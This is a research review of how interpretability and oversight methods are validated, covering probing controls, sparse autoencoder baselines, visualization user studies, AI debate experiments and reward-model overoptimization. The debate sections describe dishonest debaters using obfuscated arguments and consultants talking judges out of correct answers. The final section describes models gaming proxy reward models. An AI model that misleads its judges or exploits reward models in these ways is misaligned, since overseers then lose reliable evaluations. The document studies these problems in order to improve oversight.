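A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The complex probe's accuracy on the real tags is very slightly higher, but it is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could memorize almost any labelling.

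| Probe | Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

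Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it left selectivity at 4.1.

The untrained layers in the table processed the same word representations as ELMo's but had random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech was only 0.3 points less accurate on them than on ELMo's second layer, but the random tags were much easier to learn from the untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang inferred that probes on untrained layers rely on the identity of each word, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so probes there must use something that ELMo learned. If they are right, the small gap in accuracy doesn't mean that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

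*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, rejects the distinction behind control tasks. It defines the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The mutual information between the label T and the activations R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and better probes give tighter bounds. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can build, however complex. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information.

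Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a network's activations cannot reveal more about grammar than the sentence they are computed from, because processing cannot add information. If every sentence produces different activations, which is almost certain, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This is awkward because people who use probes usually want to know how easily the information can be read, and even an encrypted letter contains everything in the original. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of this ease.

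Instead of random labels, they proposed a control function that removes context and keeps only the identity of each word, and they measured how much information the full activations added. For BERT, another widely used language model, the activations beat this baseline on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The activations beat it on grammatical relations between words in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

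The two approaches may be closer in theory than in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), by Zhu and Rudzicz, shows that the two have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, which penalizes a probe for giving the right answer a low probability. It concludes that the two approaches should favour similar probes. But Hewitt and Liang used accuracy, and their measure's rank correlation with information gain was only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Within either approach, results using accuracy and results using cross-entropy correlated about as weakly, so the choice of score may matter as much as the choice of control.

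Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned 74.48% of the random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a network's representations contain no information about random labels.

Recent work adapts the control to the shortcut researchers worry about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the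 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measuring the effect on its ability to predict words. If the predictions do not get worse, BERT was not relying on the property, even if a probe could read it accurately. The paper found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the property mattered to the task. Removal also needs a control, because deleting almost anything from a network's activations might impair it. Even so, the result undercuts the common practice of inferring how a network works from a probe's high score.

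### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features and generated activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 features at a time. They also gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real language model.

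In the simpler version, all features were equally common. Three of the four types of SAE accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as reasonably good, but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active for each input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features, although every type accounted for 71% of the variation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them.

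The second experiment used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model made by Google. An SAE has an encoder, which determines the active features, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. The team built baselines by freezing the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder's directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points.

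They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard measures. To measure interpretability, one language model described what activated a feature, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the baselines 0.87. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.69. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.73.

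Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them, as the BatchTopK results show.

| Version of BatchTopK | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
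| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three sets of activations from two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though the differences were often small.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. Its encoder can learn freely, and its directions must only keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each can turn by up to 37 degrees. The team calculated that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out close matches, but a direction can still partly match a feature. If it starts at right angles to the feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their cosine similarity reaches 0.6.

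A stricter limit deals with much of this worry. When the team allowed a turn of only about 18 degrees, the baseline still scored 0.64 on sparse probing and 0.68 on causal editing. They attribute the probing scores to chance, since among tens of thousands of features some will match almost any concept. They present the results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. If a largely random SAE does nearly as well as a trained one on a measure, a high score cannot establish whether the trained SAE has found the language model's own features.

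The closest parallel to the saliency map test is to randomize the language model and train the SAE normally. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Heap and colleagues did this that year and found apparently interpretable features in models that had learned nothing.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some of its brain regions appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance.

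*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar false findings about neural networks and proposes a general test. A researcher applies a method to the real network and records how well the resulting explanation fits, for instance a probe's accuracy. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

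A small p-value means that networks that have learned nothing rarely produce such a good fit. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. So the test can take little compute, especially for methods like probing that do not require retraining the main network.

The researchers compared BERT with 100 randomized versions of it. Probes on the trained network could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomized networks at any layer. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is available from the words alone and survives a pass through random layers. A probe that does better than chance shows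 that the information is present, but it must also do better than probes on randomized networks to show that training added something.

The comparison also depends on which parts of the network are random. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the model's learned word representations and randomized only the later layers. The probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the word representations alone, and about 38% after the random layers. By the final layers, probes predicted location clearly better from the trained model than from the randomized ones. Randomizing the word representations too would have tested whether training had any effect, but researchers would have learned less about where in the network the knowledge arose.

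The researchers regard this kind of test as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. In one of their examples, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B will find that A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and may conclude that A produces the output. Someone who switches off A will reach the opposite conclusion on equally good evidence. Comparison with a randomized network cannot settle the dispute, because it gives no reason to prefer one unit to the other. Forcing A to 0 when the input is 1 can help settle it, because the output is still 1, which an explanation involving only A cannot account for.

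## Experiments with people: feature visualizations and debate

A comparison with random networks can show whether a score depends on training, but not whether people learn anything from an explanation. That is the main question for feature visualization, which produces pictures for people to interpret, and for debate, which is meant to help a judge choose the right answer. Researchers have tested both by giving people questions with known answers and counting how often they were right. In both cases, the conclusion depended heavily on what the comparison group received instead.

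### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph strongly activated a particular unit of GoogLeNet, and the other came from the bottom of that unit's activation range. Participants had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. In some trials, they also saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or ordinary photographs. The remaining trials had no references.

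Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without references, they did about as well as chance, which was 50%. They got 82% right with the synthetic images, so the visualizations gave them some information about the unit. They got 92% right with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right.

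A second experiment with 23 people, using the same arrangement of references, gave a wider gap: 91% with photographs against 72% with synthetic images. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain the lower scores with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also checked the suspicion that published visualizations come from unusually clear units. People did slightly better on units hand-picked for interpretability than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

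All of these scores are close to a best case, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, and photographs with similar activations would be harder to tell apart. The researchers also admitted that they were often surprised when participants answered correctly, and did not know how the participants had done it.

The photographs may seem to have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to know how networks respond to real inputs, and that supporters of feature visualization had presented its not relying on real images as a strength. That is a fair answer for anyone who only wants predictions, but it doesn't explain how participants made them. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mostly show dogs. A participant can then pick the test photograph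 with a dog in it without learning that the unit responds to eyes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimization has the advantage of separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. Comments from reviewers and audiences led Borowski's group to test this claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021).

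The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with one square area covered. The square sat where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who has learned from the reference images that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

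The study involved 323 crowdworkers, each in only one of five conditions: synthetic reference images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot, or no references. The researchers analysed 50 people per condition, all of whom had passed checks on attention and effort.

People got 60% right without references, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference. Every kind was significantly better than no references, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the other kinds. Someone who knew nothing about the unit and always chose the copy in which the main object was easier to see would have got about 63% right.

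| Task | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph, first experiment | About 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | Not reported here | 72% | 91% |
| The same, with a single reference | Not reported here | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Part of the difficulty came from the test images, since people tended to do worse on pairs in which the two copies activated the unit to a similar degree. A square of fixed size is also a crude way to isolate a cause, because it may cover only part of the relevant feature or much of the image around it.

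This evidence suggests that synthetic images do not give people the causal insight that was supposed to be their advantage over photographs. The images might still isolate the right feature, but that would be of little help to people who cannot interpret them.

### Newer visualization methods

On larger and more recent networks, the 2017 method tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret. Fel, Boissin and colleagues proposed a remedy, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). People recognize objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases to activate the unit.

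The team tested MACO with a version of the covered-photograph task. In a pilot, people who saw no visualizations got 83% right, because the less damaging square often covered the background, which gave the answer away. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They used three networks and analysed data from 174 participants.

Seeing MACO visualizations multiplied people's odds of a right answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing none, or by 2 in a version that faded out the unimportant parts of the image. The 2017 method multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which was not a significant improvement.

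MACO therefore improves on the older method for these networks, but the study had no condition with photographs. It also used only output units, which stand for named classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli". Finding out what an unnamed unit in the middle of a network responds to is harder, and people need visualizations more for that task.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with a method that adjusts an image until it produces roughly the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of real photographs. These are random photographs of the class for an output unit, and the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most for an inner one.

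In the main study, 58 people rated how well visualizations matched a class name, and how well visualizations of inner units matched photographs that strongly activated those units. They also described unlabelled visualizations in their own words, and a language program measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL did best on all three tasks. It also came first in a second study, which used a multiple-choice task based on earlier work.

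The three tasks in VITAL's main study test whether people recognize what a visualization depicts. VITAL builds images that the network represents much as it represents photographs of a class, so people should recognize the class easily even if the images don't show the features that the network relies on. For inner units, the method tries to reduce this risk by giving more weight to activations that influence the unit. Neither VITAL's main study nor MACO's compared the new method with showing people photographs, the baseline that beat the old method in 2020.

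### Early debates and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with handwritten digits in which a program was the judge. They also described an informal game for people, in which two debaters argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Such debates can end with a small piece of evidence that the judge checks directly, but most arguments in words do not.

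OpenAI researchers spent much of 2019 and 2020 looking for rules that would make natural-language debates work, using people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters often evaded challenges by speaking vaguely and then shifting their meaning, so the researchers added a form of cross-examination that held debaters to what they had meant earlier.

Beth Barnes, one of these researchers, described a problem that was harder to fix in *Debate update* (December 2020). Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 100-step argument for a conclusion that the honest debater knows is false. At least one step must be wrong, but they all look plausible and the honest debater can't tell which it is. If only one is wrong and the rules require the honest debater to challenge a single step, a random choice has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater will usually challenge a correct step and lose.

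Barnes used the term "obfuscated arguments" for arguments that contain a mistake the honest debater can't find. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. Letting the honest debater say that there must be a mistake somewhere would not solve the problem, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. The original theory avoided this problem by assuming perfect debaters, who could always find the faulty step.

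In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a modified protocol, prover–estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. Their answer is mathematical, and it is not yet known how well people could judge such debates.

### Hidden text as a stand-in for superior ability

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to measure judges' accuracy. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked judges difficult questions about long passages. People who knew the passage argued for a right and a wrong answer, and the judges, who had not read the whole passage, tried to pick the right one. Neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

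Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under a new baseline called consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had a clear advantage.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the researchers assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%. This setup imitates a bad case of training with human feedback, in which raters reward whatever sounds convincing because they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

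Khan and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs) as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered 60% of questions correctly unaided and 88% after a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. With consultancy, a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with it more often whichever answer it argued for.

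In the experiments of 2023 and 2024, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read a document. The judge saw only short quotations from it, which a tool confirmed were genuine, and one good quotation could settle the question. But debate is meant to help people supervise very capable AI systems, and a supervisor might see a whole program or proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Quotations don't help in that case, so the debaters have to break the work into steps that the judge can check, and long chains of steps make obfuscated arguments possible.

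*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters finding relevant evidence, rather than from judges evaluating arguments better. Finding evidence is useful, but a good search tool can do it too.

### Model judges without hidden text

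In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with other kinds of advantage, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not see. The other six had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and interpreting images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and either the same model or one of three weaker models judged.

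Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it did not always beat judges who answered the questions on their own. When the questions were about an article hidden from the judge, debate beat judges who answered without the article but not judges who were given it. When there was no hidden article, debate had a small advantage or none over judges answering alone, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. Adding turns or letting the judge reason at length made little difference.

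Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline because researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. Suppose an AI system answers 75% of questions correctly. A judge who always believes it would score 50% in ordinary consultancy but 75% in open consultancy, where the system chooses which answer to argue for. A debate that brought the judge to 70% would therefore beat ordinary consultancy but still be worse than trusting the system's own answers.

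In the 2024 study's open consultancy, a consultant chose which answer to argue for, and judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Training on those judgments could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In the equivalent form of debate, one debater chose an answer and another opposed it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right but much better when it was wrong. This may be the study's strongest evidence for debate, because a supervisor most needs help when the system is wrong.

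The study's model judges may also have been poor substitutes for people, because developers train language models mostly to answer questions and less to judge debates.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a model judge benefits from debate. In their version, one model writes and defends a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The judge sees the problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the judge sees the same solution and a defence of it, but there is no critic.

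The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. It scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
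| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |

With simpler instructions, the gain for the first pairing was only 7.3 points, though still significant. In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals makes a reward signal more valuable, because each wrong approval rewards a model for a faulty answer.

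In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two that failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion without checking it. A critic helps only if it knows better than the judge, which is unsurprising but useful, because developers could measure this before relying on debate. With only five pairings, the rule might not hold elsewhere, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that it could partly reflect overall differences in capability.

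Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. A single independent criticism might provide most of the benefit with less effort. More rounds may still matter during training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn during training helped a deliberately weakened judge but not their standard one.

### Judges who defer to the AI

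People judging an AI system's answer usually know, or can guess, which answer it prefers. If they think the system is generally reliable, they may just accept that answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that such deference partly explained an encouraging 2022 result, in which people with access to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

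The suspected strategy was to answer the question when one knew the answer and otherwise accept the chatbot's. This can work surprisingly well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 75% of the time on the rest. Together they score

30% + 70% × 75% = 82.5%,

without the person evaluating a single argument. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person knows. In the 2022 data on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. This is consistent with the strategy, although people may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest.

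Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban that few participants could answer alone. They told 192 people that the model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, three of which the model had got right beforehand. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. This was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

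Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-turn debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. An exploratory analysis found that seeing both sides helped when the model was wrong. The model judges in the 2024 study showed a similar pattern, which makes it more credible that opposing arguments mainly help catch errors.

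In a larger experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and then researched it online for up to about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. The list did not help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it, while the AI was right 75% of the time. After researching, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when they were wrong.

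Neither experiment tested a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about other methods of supervision. The results do raise the standard for success, because a judge with help should do better than one who simply defers to the AI. If the AI is already right 75% of the time, a judge who reaches 75% with help has not met that standard.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

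In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the judges already had opinions. Of the 68 people recruited, half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical. Each judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources.

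Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. About half of that gap came from consultancy making these judges less accurate, because consultants talked them out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge who had started out right, only 39.5% of answers stayed correct. Skeptical judges improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not significant.

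Debate's gain of 6.9 points is more useful for deciding whether to use it than its advantage over ordinary consultancy, which is a weak baseline. Part of that gain may have come from the cited sources, which gave the debaters information that the judges lacked.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar experiment on less familiar topics, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants, spread across five conditions, judged only one session.

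| Study and judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, individual judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but it comes from one of the five conditions. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. The group started below chance, so a debate that merely confused people into guessing would have raised their score to about 50%. With 92 answers, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

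Other results from the study make a real effect more likely. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. In a reanalysis of the same data, a confidence-weighted vote of individual answers reached 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8%.

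In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance, so it is unclear whether what they learned carried over.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others showed no significant change. The stronger models' training data probably included the relevant facts already, so the debates could add little.

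When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about a topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. The instructions are also an imperfect substitute for a person's convictions, because the researchers told each model both to keep its assigned perspective and to abandon it for good reasons. A model that did not change its answer may only have been following the instruction to keep its perspective.

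### Debaters without practice against the judge

In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, the debaters were ordinary language models that followed written instructions and had not been trained on the decisions of the people they were trying to persuade. The results show that debate helped particular groups of people with particular questions. This is a necessary step, because a method that failed these tests would be a poor candidate for harder work.

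Training the debaters could make judges less accurate. Suppose a judge is 95% accurate in ordinary debates, reaching the wrong verdict in one out of 20. A debater rewarded for every win has an incentive to find the kind of argument that produces the wrong verdict and use it whenever it can. If it succeeds, the same judge could be wrong much more often. The honest debater would also be training, and might learn to expose such arguments. Debates between models that have not been trained to debate cannot show which debater would improve faster.

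Kenton and colleagues noted in their 2024 study that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only once training has converged, meaning that the debaters have stopped finding better strategies. The feature visualization experiments have a similar limit, because their participants looked at images from ordinary networks, not from networks altered to produce misleading ones.

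## Training runs: reward models and debate under optimization

A reward model, like a debate judge, can go from making mistakes rarely on a fixed set of answers to making them often once a model is trained to get high ratings from it.

The simplest case of optimization is to generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that about one answer in a hundred is wrong and still gets the highest possible score. This reward model would look excellent on a fixed test. But if a developer generates 100 answers, the chance that at least one is such a wrong answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 answers the chance is over 99%, and the developer will almost always keep a wrong answer.

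To detect this, researchers have to optimize against the judge and then measure quality another way. They have used fresh human judgments, a second reward model, and problems with known answers.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model did well on fixed tests. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger version of the reward model preferred the edited summary 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the original 97.2% of the time. The tests did expose one bias, towards longer summaries. When an improvement shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time,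 compared with 76.4% for people.

The team then tested how much optimization an earlier version of the reward model could withstand. The summarizers trained on

reward model's score − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the summarizer in training gives to a summary, and p_old is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term penalizes drifting away from the original model. With a smaller β, the summarizer can go further in search of a high score.

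The researchers trained summarizers with different values of β and asked people to compare the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The over-trained summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

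After moderate training, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even when the researchers adjusted for length. A developer has to stop training before the summaries get worse, but can't use the reward model's score to decide when, because it keeps rising.

### A formula for over-training

Plotting a precise curve takes many new human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized language models against a proxy and checked the answers with the gold model.

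They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of p_new / p_old. Its square root, d, serves as the distance between the two models. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

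The gold score starts at zero, the original model's average, and follows a different curve for each method of optimization:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the penalty in the summarization experiment.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. One unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

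| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, a developer who chose from 60,000 answers would get a worse result than one who chose from ten.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72, where the gold score is about 1.36. The gold score falls back to its starting value of zero at d = 7.39 and reaches −1.51 at d = 10, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

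Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards. They also found that larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimization. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

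They had guessed that two proxies with the same error on a fixed test of held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true quality of an answer is then

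average quality + (how far the proxy score is above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If noise and quality vary equally, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point better, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any that the proxy saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

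One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The smooth curves show averages over many questions, and the scores on a single question may not follow them.

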